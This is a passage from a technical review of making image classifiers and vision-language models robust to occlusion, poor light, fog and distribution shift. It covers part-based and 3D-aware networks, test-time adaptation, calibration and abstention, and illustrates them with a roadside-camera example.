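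p(f | y, m) = [α₁ × e^(σ μ₁·f) + … + α_K × e^(σ μ_K·f)] / Z

The product μ·f is largest when the two vectors point in the same direction, σ is fixed at 30, and Z is a constant. The best-fitting occluder model gives a likelihood q(f) in the same way. If π is the assumed probability that a position is hidden, the score for the whole picture is

score(y, m) = product over all positions of max[(1 − π) × p(f | y, m), π × q(f)]

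The network keeps the best of the four poses for each class and then chooses the class with the highest score.

Suppose a tree hides the rear wheel of a bus in a picture with only four positions. The likelihoods below are invented. With π = 0.5, the prior multiplies every score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

| What the position shows | Bus template | Car template | Occluder |
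|---|---|---|---|
| Front window | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rear window | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Front wheel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Tree in front of the rear wheel | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Without the occluder model, the bus scores 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.00024 and the car 0.0015, so one hidden wheel produces the wrong answer. With the occluder model, the last position counts as 0.1 for both classes, so the bus scores 0.024 and the car 0.003. The calculation also marks the last position as hidden, although nobody labelled any obstacles for training. If the tree covered all four positions, the two classes would have equal scores.

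The training loss combines the usual cross-entropy with two terms that improve how well the dictionary and templates fit the training features. In a longer paper also called *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested models on images of vehicles with and without artificial occlusion. ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet-50, averaged 83.4% accuracy. A CompositionalNet built on it averaged 94.1% with the two terms and 84.4% without them.

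The next table gives accuracy in per cent on photographs of vehicles behind real obstacles, by the share of the vehicle that is hidden.

| Network | Training pictures | 0% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Unobstructed | 99.1 | 88.7 | 78.8 | 63.0 |
| VGG-16 | With erased patches | 99.3 | 90.9 | 87.5 | 75.3 |
| VGG-16 | With pasted occluders | 99.3 | 92.3 | 89.9 | 80.8 |
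| CompositionalNet on VGG-16 | Unobstructed | 99.4 | 95.3 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| CompositionalNet on VGG-16 | With pasted occluders | 99.4 | 95.8 | 91.8 | 90.4 |
| ResNeXt | Unobstructed | 99.5 | 92.9 | 87.6 | 73.9 |
| ResNeXt | With pasted occluders | 99.6 | 94.5 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| CompositionalNet on ResNeXt | Unobstructed | 99.0 | 94.8 | 93.5 | 91.8 |
| CompositionalNet on ResNeXt | With pasted occluders | 99.0 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 91.8 |

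When both networks trained only on unobstructed vehicles, the CompositionalNet built on ResNeXt correctly identified 13 more of the 73 most heavily hidden vehicles than ordinary ResNeXt did. But pasting occluders into the training pictures brought ordinary ResNeXt to within two correct answers of the CompositionalNet. A team that can paste in realistic occluders can therefore get most of the benefit without changing its network.

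The pasted occluders need to cover the positions that occur in use. In the 2019 study, Kortylewski and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with occluders only in the right half. It did well with occluders there but failed to generalise to other positions. A CompositionalNet is more useful when nobody can predict where the occluders will be or what they will look like.

The artificial tests also support the earlier argument that real objects mislead a network more than plain patches do. With 40–60% of the vehicle hidden, VGG-16 scored 92.0% when the occluders were white boxes and 79.6% when they were objects. The occluders also differed in shape, so appearance may not explain the whole gap. The CompositionalNet built on VGG-16 scored 98.4% and 94.6% in the same two tests.

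For detection, Kortylewski and colleagues used an object's visible parts to predict two opposite corners of its bounding box, so that the box could extend over the hidden part. They also weighted the surroundings separately from the object. A detector needs a lower threshold to find half-hidden objects, but it may then report an aeroplane in a patch of blue sky. Reducing the weight of the surroundings makes this error less likely.

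### NeMo and the use of 3D shape

Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille (2021), in *NeMo*, went further and gave the network a 3D model of each class. NeMo estimates an object's pose and stores a feature vector at each of many points on the surface of the model. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors.
2. The program draws the stored features as they would appear in 144 different poses and picks the pose that matches the picture best.
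3. It adjusts the three rotation angles little by little to improve the match.

If θ is the stored feature that falls on a position and β is a typical background feature, the mismatch is roughly

sum over positions on the object of min(‖f − θ‖², ‖f − β‖²) + sum over all other positions of ‖f − β‖²

The minimum in the first sum lets a hidden position count as background, so it serves the same purpose as the occluder model in a CompositionalNet.

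A plain box can replace the detailed 3D model in NeMo. With one box per class, NeMo estimated the pose to within 30 degrees in 46.8% of pictures where 60–80% of the object was hidden. With a detailed model it did so in 41.3%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 did so in 43.1%. Wang and colleagues think simplifying the detailed models may have removed important parts.

NeMo's treatment of hidden positions contributes little to its accuracy. In a version with several boxes per class, removing this treatment lowered the score at the highest level of occlusion from 47.1% to 44.4%, while replacing the specially trained encoder with a standard one lowered it to 26.9%. The special training makes the features of different parts distinct, so that a front tyre doesn't match a rear one.

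Zhao and colleagues compared NeMo with an ordinary ResNet-50 on OOD-CV-v2. The table gives the percentage of poses estimated to within 30 degrees.

| Unusual factor | ResNet-50 | NeMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 66.7 |
| Pose | 45.2 | 56.9 |
| Shape | 43.5 | 51.7 |
| Texture | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Context | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| Weather | 49.5 | 49.8 |
| Occlusion | 41.6 | 62.2 or 50.8 |

The gains are large for unusual poses and shapes, but smaller than the published margins of error for texture, context and weather. Training NeMo with AugMix raised its score in unusual weather from 49.8% to 56.7%, so a team can combine a 3D structure with edited training pictures.

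The paper gives two figures for NeMo under occlusion, 62.2% in one table and 50.8% in another. The higher one may come from an older test. In the original NeMo paper, the version with one box per class scored 76.0%, 63.9% and 46.8% at three levels of occlusion, which average 62.2%. That figure would also mean occlusion lowered NeMo's score by only 4.5 points, which would be odd when every other factor lowered it by about 10 or more. 50.8% is therefore the safer figure, and it is still 9 points above ResNet-50.

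NeMo had much less of an advantage in a different comparison. Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *NOVUM*, tested it without occlusion on an earlier version of the benchmark. They found that 51.6% of its pose estimates were within 30 degrees of the true pose, against 51.8% for ResNet-50. NeMo was still ahead at a stricter limit of 10 degrees, by 21.9% to 18.0%. Pretraining may have made up for ResNet-50's lack of 3D structure, since Jesslen and colleagues fine-tuned their ResNet-50, while Zhao and colleagues had trained their pose networks from random weights.

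NeMo also takes about 8 seconds per picture and needs the object's position and size, as well as a separate network for each class. NOVUM removes some of these limits. It uses one encoder for all classes and represents each class by about 1,100 soft blobs arranged in a box, each with its own feature vector. To score a class, it finds the best match for each position in the picture among that class's blobs and the background features, then adds up the match scores. It ignores the blobs' 3D arrangement at this stage, which lets it process 50 pictures a second.

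The table compares NOVUM's classification accuracy, in per cent, with that of two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. The last two columns are averages.

| Network | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden | Five other unusual factors | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.8 | 77.8 | 45.2 | 51.4 | 78.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 95.3 | 81.3 | 50.9 | 56.0 | 85.6 |
| Swin-T | 93.6 | 77.5 | 46.2 | 64.2 | 78.9 |
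| ViT | 94.7 | 80.3 | 49.4 | 59.0 | 87.6 |
| NOVUM | 97.2 | 88.3 | 59.2 | 85.2 | 91.3 |

NOVUM was ahead on every test, but its real advantage over ResNet-50 on the five unusual factors is probably smaller than the 34 points measured. ResNet-50 averaged about 70% on the same five factors in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which used cropped objects and a larger set of pictures.

The exact shape hardly matters for NOVUM either. Arranging the blobs in a sphere gave 59.0% at the highest occlusion level. Using a single feature vector per class gave 44.0%, so most of the benefit seems to come from learning separate features for separate parts.

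### Convolutional networks and transformers

Evidence is mixed on whether convolutional networks or transformers cope better with changed conditions. Zhao and colleagues replaced ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with Swin-T, a transformer, in classification, detection and pose estimation, and found no difference in robustness beyond the margin of error. They note that this contrasts with earlier work.

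Of the four ordinary networks that Jesslen and colleagues tested, Swin-T did best on the five unusual factors, ConvNeXt under occlusion and ViT on corruptions. Their occlusion results conflict with those of Ruiz and colleagues, who found that Swin did better than ConvNeXt when much of a rendered object was hidden. The difference could come from the images, since Ruiz and colleagues slid a few objects across a rendered kitchen scene, while Jesslen and colleagues pasted many kinds of object onto photographs.

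Differences within a family can be as large as those between families. ConvNeXt and ResNet-50 are both convolutional, but ConvNeXt scored 6.9 points higher on corrupted images. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the design, because newer networks usually come with newer training methods and the ViT here has about three times as many parameters as Swin-T. A team should choose between specific pretrained models by testing them under its own conditions, rather than relying on family.

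### Recurrent networks

Most image-recognition networks are feedforward, meaning they pass a picture through their layers once. A recurrent network feeds some layers' outputs back into the same layer or an earlier one and repeats the process, so later passes can correct the first answer.

The idea comes partly from research on the brain. Tang, Buia and colleagues (2014), in *A role for recurrent processing in object completion*, recorded from electrodes in 18 people with epilepsy as they looked at whole objects and at objects with only 9–25% of their area visible. Signals that distinguished the objects appeared about 100 milliseconds later for the partly visible ones. This delay fits with repeated processing, but the results on rotated objects showed that a delay alone doesn't prove it.

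Ernst, Triesch and Burwick (2019), in *Recurrent Connectivity Aids Recognition of Partly Occluded Objects*, tested small networks on rendered pictures of 79 household objects, each behind two others. The recurrent network made four passes. The table compares its accuracy in per cent with that of the best feedforward network, which had slightly more weights. The networks in two of the columns received pictures from two cameras 6.8 centimetres apart.

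| Share hidden | Feedforward, one camera | Recurrent, one camera | Feedforward, two cameras | Recurrent, two cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.4 | 96.7 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| 40% | 93.1 | 93.3 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| 60% | 82.7 | 83.7 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| 80% | 48.3 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 84.7 |

The recurrent network was consistently better, but never by more than 1.5 points. Adding a second camera raised accuracy by about 35 points when 80% of the object was hidden. The objects were only 50 centimetres away, so the two cameras had clearly different views. To get the same difference in angle for a van 20 metres away, the cameras would have to be about 2.7 metres apart.

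Recurrence helped more when the occluders looked like the targets. In *Recurrent Connections Aid Occluded Object Recognition by Discounting Occluders* (Ernst, Triesch and Burwick, 2019), networks had to recognise a digit behind other digits. With four digits in front, the recurrent network's error rate was 45.5%, compared with 51.2% for the best feedforward network. With each pass, the recurrent network's features became more like those for the unobstructed target and less like those for the occluders.

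These comparisons matched the number of weights but not the amount of computation. A recurrent network that makes four passes does several times as much computation as one that makes a single pass, and a deeper feedforward network might benefit just as much from the extra computation. Zhu and colleagues' recurrent memory also lowered accuracy when real objects covered the vehicles. The evidence is too weak to recommend recurrence as a first remedy for occlusion.

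### Many classes and web-scale encoders

Part-based designs perform less well with many classes. Kortylewski and colleagues tested CompositionalNets on subsets of ImageNet, with objects pasted over 60–80% of the target. With 25 classes, a CompositionalNet scored 31.3% and a ResNeXt trained with erased patches scored 20.7%. With 100 classes, the scores were 16.0% and 10.5%, and the CompositionalNet scored 2.9 points lower than the ResNeXt on unobstructed objects. Even the CompositionalNet's smaller lead on obstructed objects may be overstated, because training with erased patches had helped less than training with pasted objects in the vehicle tests.

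Designs with 3D models also need pose labels. PASCAL3D+ has about 920 training pictures per class. Annotation for OOD-CV-v2 took 15 minutes per picture, and at that rate, labelling 920 pictures for each of 1,000 classes would take 230,000 hours. Jesslen and colleagues call the need for pose labels a limitation and point to research on aligning objects from very few examples. CompositionalNets don't need pose labels because they learn their poses from class labels alone.

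Web-scale encoders recognise objects from many angles and don't need pose labels or a separate model of each class, so they are the better starting point for a system with hundreds of classes. Part-based designs are still useful, because a developer can add a dictionary, templates and an occluder model to any encoder that outputs a grid of features. Kortylewski and colleagues kept their encoder frozen and found that training it along with these components made little difference.

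Their encoders were pretrained only on ImageNet, however, so the gains may not carry over to a web-scale encoder, which has probably already been trained on many partly hidden objects and leaves less for the added structure to improve. If the encoder is a vision transformer, an obstacle can also alter the features of the visible parts, because the patches exchange information, and an occluder model that works position by position can't undo that change.

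A fair trial would combine the same frozen encoder in turn with an ordinary classifier, an ordinary classifier trained on images with pasted occluders, and a part-based model. For the roadside camera, the team would test all three on several hundred real photographs of half-hidden vehicles.

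## Correcting the image or adapting the model in use

If a trained model still fails under some condition, then as new pictures arrive, developers can change them to look more like the training pictures or adjust the model to suit them. Neither approach needs labels for the new pictures.

### Choosing the most typical version of a picture

A photograph of a bicycle taken with a tilted camera is easier to classify once a program has turned it upright, but the program has to work out which way is up. Test-time canonicalisation, the method of Singhal and colleagues, does this by trial:

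1. Make several versions of the picture, for example by turning it in steps of 45 degrees.
2. Use models pretrained on web images to score how typical each version looks.
3. Give the most typical version to the classifier.

One score comes from CLIP and is lower for more typical pictures:

energy = mean class score − 0.5 × highest class score

Suppose the upright picture scores 0.30 for "bicycle" and 0.15 for both "car" and "chair". Its energy is the average score minus half the highest, which is 0.20 − 0.15, or 0.05. If the tilted picture scores 0.22, 0.20 and 0.21, its energy is 0.21 − 0.11, or 0.10, so the program chooses the upright picture, which has the lower energy. The program also scores each version with an image generator. It adds noise to the version and measures how well the generator can predict that noise, which is easier for typical pictures.

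A photograph and a copy turned by 90 degrees produce the same eight versions, apart from lost corners. The program therefore picks the same version from both, and the classifier gives the same answer. That answer can still be wrong if the classifier doesn't handle the chosen version well.

There are too many possible colour versions of an image to try them all, so the program tries some and uses their scores to choose which to try next. For viewpoint changes, another generator builds a 3D model from the single photograph and renders it from 60 directions. The times below are for unoptimised code running on one graphics card, and the viewpoint times come from a faster card than the others.

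| Change | Versions tried | Effect on accuracy | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-plane rotation (CLIP on ImageNet) | 8 | 67.0% → 73.9% | 0.47 |
| Contrast | 12 | +4.1 points on average | 1.2 |
| Colour of the light | 35 | +9.9 points on average | 5.2 |
| Viewpoint (hardest rendered view) | 61 | 12.0% → 62.0% | 13.3 |

The viewpoint method takes 13.3 seconds, in which time a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 185 metres, so the method suits a photo archive better than a vehicle.

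The gain for viewpoint also depends partly on how the test frames were chosen. Singhal and colleagues selected 1,504 real video frames in which the classifier gave the right class a probability below 0.3. Their method raised accuracy on these frames from 5.7% to 49.5%, but almost any change would have helped, and turning the frames at random raised it to 38.8%. Always using the same view of the generated 3D model gave 45.9%, so choosing the most typical view added only 3.6 points.

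The method can also worsen images that needed no correction. The next table shows ImageNet accuracy (%) with and without the search over eight rotations.

| Classifier | Upright, without | Upright, with | Randomly turned, without | Randomly turned, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 62.4 |
| Vision transformer | 79.4 | 72.7 | 58.8 | 71.2 |
| CLIP | 77.1 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 73.9 |

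The method lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 8.9 points on upright pictures and raises it by 13.4 points on turned ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 40% of pictures are at random angles. For CLIP, the threshold is about 22%. In a preliminary experiment, a quick check distinguished upright pictures from turned ones with 95% accuracy, which would let the program leave most upright pictures unchanged.

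Developers still have to decide which kind of change to undo. The evidence on night pictures is also limited. The day version scored better than the night version in 91% of 2,000 pairs of rendered street scenes, but this test didn't measure recognition, and a real night photograph has no day version to choose.

### Brightening dark pictures

Low-light enhancement software brightens a picture and usually removes noise. In DarkQA, the simulated-darkness test described earlier, Park and colleagues ran pictures through four such programs before giving them to vision-language models. One program, DarkIR, improved accuracy at the darkest levels but reduced it at milder ones. Results varied by program, and none restored the accuracy the models had on well-lit pictures.

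Enhancement can remove details that a model needs. Suppose a distant reflector is one pixel wide and 30 units brighter than its surroundings, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours lowers both the noise and the reflector's extra brightness to 3.3. The picture looks cleaner to a person, but the reflector is harder to detect because its extra brightness has fallen from three times the noise to the same level as the noise. A large object keeps its full 30 units, so it becomes easier to detect.

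This may be why enhancement hurt at the milder levels, where there was more fine detail to lose, though Park and colleagues did not test this. Brightening can also cause saturation. Multiplying pixel values of 40 and 60 by eight takes both past the maximum of 255, so both are clipped to 255.

A team using enhancement should measure its effect at each light level and switch it on only where it helps. The camera's exposure settings can indicate the light level.

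### Drawing the hidden part of an object

An image generator can fill in the hidden part of an object. *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (Yun and Yang, 2026) uses vision-language models to guide the drawing. One program finds whatever is blocking the object, and a small vision-language model names the object and estimates whether much of it is missing. If so, GPT-4o describes the hidden part and estimates boxes of different sizes that might hold the whole object. The generator then draws the hidden part inside the smallest box and moves to a larger one if the object touches the edge.

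CLIP then classified the completed objects into 80 classes. Its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 45.1% for objects visible in one piece, and from 21.1% to 40.0% for objects that an obstacle had split into several pieces. With an earlier completion method, the accuracies were 44.7% and 34.5%, respectively. The starting scores are low partly because each object was cut out and placed on a white background, without its usual surroundings.

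These gains are weak evidence that drawing the hidden part helps recognition, because the generator's instructions already contain the vision-language model's guess at the object's name. If the guess is "bicycle", the generator draws bicycle parts and CLIP is more likely to label the image "bicycle". A fairer test would compare CLIP's accuracy on the completed images with the accuracy of the guessed names.

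The generator can also add false content. Without guidance, it sometimes drew an unrelated object in place of the missing part of a bicycle. Even with guidance, GPT-4o once described a woman as holding a microphone that wasn't in the picture. Limiting the area the generator drew reduced such errors.

Filling in the hidden part of an object can also create false confidence. If the visible part fits a van and a truck equally well, the right probability for each is 50%. The generator has to draw one of them, and a classifier shown a complete van may then report "van" with 99% confidence. A safety system should use the classifier's confidence on the original image.

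### Re-creating the training camera's view

A robot whose camera has moved has an advantage over a program with only one photograph, because it often has a second camera and the positions of both can be measured. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives the current images and camera positions to a network that generates the images the training cameras would have captured. The robot-control model receives these generated images and is itself unchanged.

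In simulation, the control model π0.5, a successor to π0, succeeded in 45.0% of attempts after large movements of the main camera (up to 15 centimetres and 60 degrees). Re-creating the original view raised this to 92.5%, while further training from many viewpoints raised it to 86.2%. When the wrist camera moved instead, re-creating its original view raised success on a set of long tasks from 28.6% to 88.6%. This method also worked on a real robot arm in four tasks, though with only ten attempts at each.

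Drawing two views takes about 37 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, which fits within the 100 milliseconds between the control model's decisions. However, the drawing network needed training on simulated scenes before it worked in the simulator. Without that training, success on the long tasks with a moved main camera was 33.2%, worse than the 49.0% with no correction. Heo and colleagues report that the method can fail when the only camera is far from the original position, or when large areas are hidden. The network then has to predict surfaces that no camera sees.

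### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Developers can also leave the picture alone and adjust the model. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each filter's response u:

output = γ × (u − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's responses, and γ and β are learned weights. In ordinary use, μ and σ are fixed values from training. In 2020, researchers proposed recalculating them from the new pictures instead.

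Suppose a filter's responses in training had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and its response to a wheel was 18. The rescaled response is (18 − 10)/4 = 2. In fog, the mean falls to 6, the standard deviation to 2 and the response to the wheel to 10. With the training statistics, the rescaled response to the wheel is now (10 − 10)/4 = 0, the same as for an average patch of road. With the fog statistics, it is (10 − 6)/2 = 2 again. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) shows algebraically that this type of correction is exact if the shift changes only the mean and spread of the responses.

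The new statistics are misleading if the batch is unusual in some other way. If every picture in the batch shows a wheel in the same place, the mean there moves towards the response to wheels, and subtracting it removes the signal that the network needs. A batch that mixes conditions also gives misleading statistics. If half the responses come from clear pictures and half from foggy ones, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation about 3.7. The wheel then gives 2.7 in clear weather and 0.5 in fog, instead of 2 in both. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) attributes the poor results of existing methods on mixed streams of pictures to this failure of normalisation.

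### Making predictions more confident

TENT, a method from 2021, recalculates the statistics and also adjusts γ and β to lower the entropy of the model's predictions:

entropy = −[p₁ × ln p₁ + … + p_C × ln p_C]

where p₁ to p_C are the probabilities of the C classes. For two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. TENT therefore makes the model more confident in whatever answer it already prefers. This helps if the preferred answers are mostly right.

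Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, reran both methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. As in the original papers, the gains were largest where the unadapted model was weakest. At the highest severity, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 79.6% with new statistics and to 81.4% with TENT. At the lowest, it rose from 86.9% to 90.4% and 90.9% respectively. Most of the gain in both cases came from the new statistics alone.

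The gains were about 26 to 28 points for noise but only 5 for weather and brightness. Both methods also slightly reduced accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mainly mild fog, brightness and contrast changes. The model was already at least 90% accurate in those conditions, and TENT lowered its accuracy by up to about one point. A roadside camera that works mostly in good daylight could lose a little accuracy for much of the day.

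### Single pictures, uneven classes and changing conditions

These tests used batches of 200 pictures with the same corruption. With batches of 32, new statistics still gave 82.3% on a subset of conditions, compared with 68.5% for the unadapted model. Even batches of 32 are too large for a camera that must give a result after every picture.

*The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that update the model after each picture. The table gives ResNet-50's average accuracy in per cent on severely corrupted ImageNet pictures. "Reset" means the model returned to its original weights before each new corruption. EATA and SAR are later methods that skip pictures the model is unsure about, and OriTTA is the paper's own method.

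| Method | Reset, classes mixed | Reset, one class at a time | No reset, classes mixed | No reset, one class at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 24.1 | 24.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| EATA | 38.2 | 30.8 | 27.3 | 7.6 |
| SAR | 35.9 | 35.9 | 12.7 | 21.6 |
| OriTTA | 49.6 | 49.0 | 40.8 | about 42 |

This ResNet-50 used group normalisation, which calculates its statistics separately for each image. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found networks with group normalisation more stable than those with batch normalisation, but TENT still collapsed when conditions changed and the model was not reset.

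A model that adapts by lowering the entropy of its predictions, which makes it more certain of them, can end up giving nearly every picture the same few answers, probably because its errors reinforce themselves. Suppose the model gives a van at dusk a 60% probability of being a truck. Lowering the entropy raises that to, say, 65%, and because the model uses the same weights for all pictures, the next van may start at 65%. Skipping uncertain pictures doesn't stop this once the model is confidently wrong.

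Whether a model collapses can depend on the random seed. Hwang and colleagues repeated the fog test 100 times with different seeds. One method, ReCAP, fell below 5% accuracy in 33 runs. Its average across all 100 was 39%, so the other 67 must have averaged about 57%. A team that ran the test once would have had a two-in-three chance of missing the problem, while ten runs would reduce that chance to about 2%.

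OriTTA didn't collapse in any of the 100 runs. It calculates a fixed target for each class before any new pictures arrive, and it updates the model only on pictures whose features lie close to the target for the predicted class. It also stores one picture per predicted class and regularly reclassifies them. If it assigns more than a quarter of them to the same class, it restores the original weights. The older methods don't always collapse either. Guha Majumdar and Saha found no sign of it over 256 batches of changing corruptions, probably because each update drew on many pictures.

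### CLIP-style models and time limits

Adaptation has brought smaller gains for CLIP. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 methods. On four sets of naturally shifted pictures, CLIP averaged 57.2% accuracy without adaptation and 63.0% with the best method. On corrupted pictures, it averaged 25.5% without adaptation and 30.9% with the best method, which was a different one. Two methods reduced accuracy on the corrupted pictures to about 4%.

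Much of the gain came from using more altered copies of each picture, such as random crops, rather than from stronger updates. One method changes no weights and takes a vote among CLIP's most confident predictions on these copies. It reached 60.9% accuracy on the natural shifts but lowered accuracy on corruptions to 23.0%.

Adaptation also takes time, and a live camera may have to skip pictures while the model updates. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, count a skipped picture as an error. Adaptation then pays off only if

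accuracy on processed pictures > ordinary accuracy / share of pictures processed

An adapted model that can process only half the pictures cannot classify more of them correctly than an ordinary model that is 60% accurate, because it would need an accuracy above 120%. The method that was usually best without time limits lost in 211 of 240 tests with them. Sreeram and colleagues cite a generator-based method of correcting pictures that is 810 times slower than ordinary classification.

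### What a test before deployment can cover

The remedies differ in whether the system in use is still the one that the team tested.

| Remedy | What changes in use | What to test beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the picture | Nothing, if the generator's random numbers are fixed | The whole chain, on ordinary and changed pictures |
| New statistics from site pictures, then frozen | Nothing | The adjusted model, like any other |
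| New statistics for every batch | Each answer depends on the other pictures in the batch | Realistic batches, including uneven classes and mixed conditions |
| Weight updates with a reset after every picture | Nothing lasting | The model together with its update step |
| Weight updates without a reset | The model itself | Long recorded streams, in many different orders |

Only the last remedy lets the model drift indefinitely from the version that passed the test. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model can lose abilities that its developers validated before deployment. Testing on recorded streams can reveal some of these losses, but the streams can't include every sequence of weather, traffic and light that the camera will record in use.

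For the roadside camera, a safer first step than continuous updates is to calculate separate statistics for day and night from a few hundred pictures each, then freeze and test both versions. A team that does update continuously should keep the tested weights, regularly run the current model on a fixed set of labelled pictures, and restore the tested weights if accuracy falls. That set needs ordinary daytime pictures as well as difficult ones, because a model adapting to a week of fog may get worse on clear days, and its accuracy on foggy pictures would not show this.

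## Recognising bad conditions and handing over

None of these remedies removes every failure. On some nights the roadside camera still won't be able to tell a van from a truck, and a wrong answer can then do more harm than no answer. If the system detects the problem, it could abstain, pass the picture to a person or use another sensor. A vehicle could also slow down.

### Confidence and calibration

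A classifier's confidence is usually the probability it gives to the class it chooses. The model is calibrated if that confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the pictures to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. Testers sort pictures into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over bins of (share of pictures in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

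Suppose a model has an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90 on 60% of the pictures, and an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.50 on the other 40%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07.

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the class scores by a constant T before the model turns them into probabilities. If two classes score 3 and 1, the model's confidence in the first is 88%, and setting T to 2 lowers it to 73%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose T on labelled pictures, which are usually in-distribution.

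Calibration can fail when the mix of pictures changes, even if the model behaves the same on each kind. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to certain day and night pictures, and is right on 90% of the day ones and 50% of the night ones. If three quarters of these pictures are from the day, its accuracy on them is 80%, which matches its confidence. If three quarters are from the night, its accuracy is 60% but its confidence is still 0.8, so no single temperature T can calibrate the model for both mixes.

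In 2019, Ovadia and others showed that models' estimates of their own uncertainty get worse under distribution shift. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, a 2025 comparison of calibration methods, treats this as a major problem for image classifiers. Older networks were typically already overconfident, and shift made them more so.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer model designs, including ConvNeXt and EVA, with three older ones. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the newer models were underconfident, and ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094 was worse than the 0.038 of an older vision transformer. On ImageNetV2, the newly collected photographs, the newer models' ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while the older models' rose by between 0.016 and 0.051.

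The newer models may still be poor at detecting their own errors. Shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, and in the newer models this partly cancelled the initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence, so it can no longer offset the effect of shift. The correction cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary pictures to 0.016, but it raised EVA's by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest severities of corruption. A team that recalibrates a model on daytime pictures should therefore also check its calibration on night-time pictures.

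### Answering only above a threshold

In selective prediction, the system answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold. The figures below are invented for the roadside model, which is right on 95% of day pictures and 60% of night pictures.

| Threshold | Day pictures answered (%) | Errors among those (%) | Night pictures answered (%) | Errors among those (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5.0 | 100 | 40 |
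| 0.60 | 95 | 3.7 | 80 | 35 |
| 0.80 | 85 | 2.4 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 70 | 1.0 | 40 | 25 |

A team that wants at most 1% errors and tests only by day would choose a threshold of 0.95. At night, the system would abstain more often, but a quarter of its remaining answers would be wrong. Abstaining also creates work for people. If the camera takes 10,000 pictures in a day and the system leaves 3,000 unanswered, a person who needs ten seconds for each would spend more than eight hours on them.

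Real models can do worse than this example. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 encoders for satellite images and found that under the heaviest simulated cloud, the models gave an answer for almost every picture, although their average accuracy was only 15%.

Abstention requires right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gives every picture a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which pictures to answer. A better measure than calibration is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

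A vision-language model's confidence in an answer can be measured by the number it writes when asked how confident it is, or by the average probability it gave to the answer's tokens. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two measures on 100 food photographs with four possible answers each. The table gives results for a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL.

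| Change to the pictures | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, written confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe glare | 87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe motion blur | 93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderate darkness | 92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe darkness | 22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability was the better signal except in severe darkness, where the software cut brightness to 15% and added noise. Accuracy there was no better than guessing, yet the model's written confidence still averaged 0.87. A second small model, SmolVLM, failed in the same way. The high AUROC values are rough estimates because each is based on only 7 to 13 wrong answers, but the failure in darkness is clear. Temperature scaling made calibration in darkness worse, raising the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.65 to 0.76.

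### Checking the image before the answer

Ferdous concludes that a system that may operate in severe darkness needs to check the image before running the model. A program can do this without recognising any objects, by measuring the share of saturated pixels, the contrast and the sharpness, and by reading the camera's exposure settings. On a moving vehicle, a patch of the image that stays the same while the rest of the scene moves is probably dirt on the lens.

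A fixed camera can also use a landmark to measure fog. Suppose the black and white halves of a board 100 metres away differ in brightness by 0.8 on a clear day and by 0.16 in fog. By the fog formula given earlier, 20% of the light gets through over 100 metres and 4% would get through over 200 metres. The team can use such figures to estimate the distance beyond which the system should stop answering.

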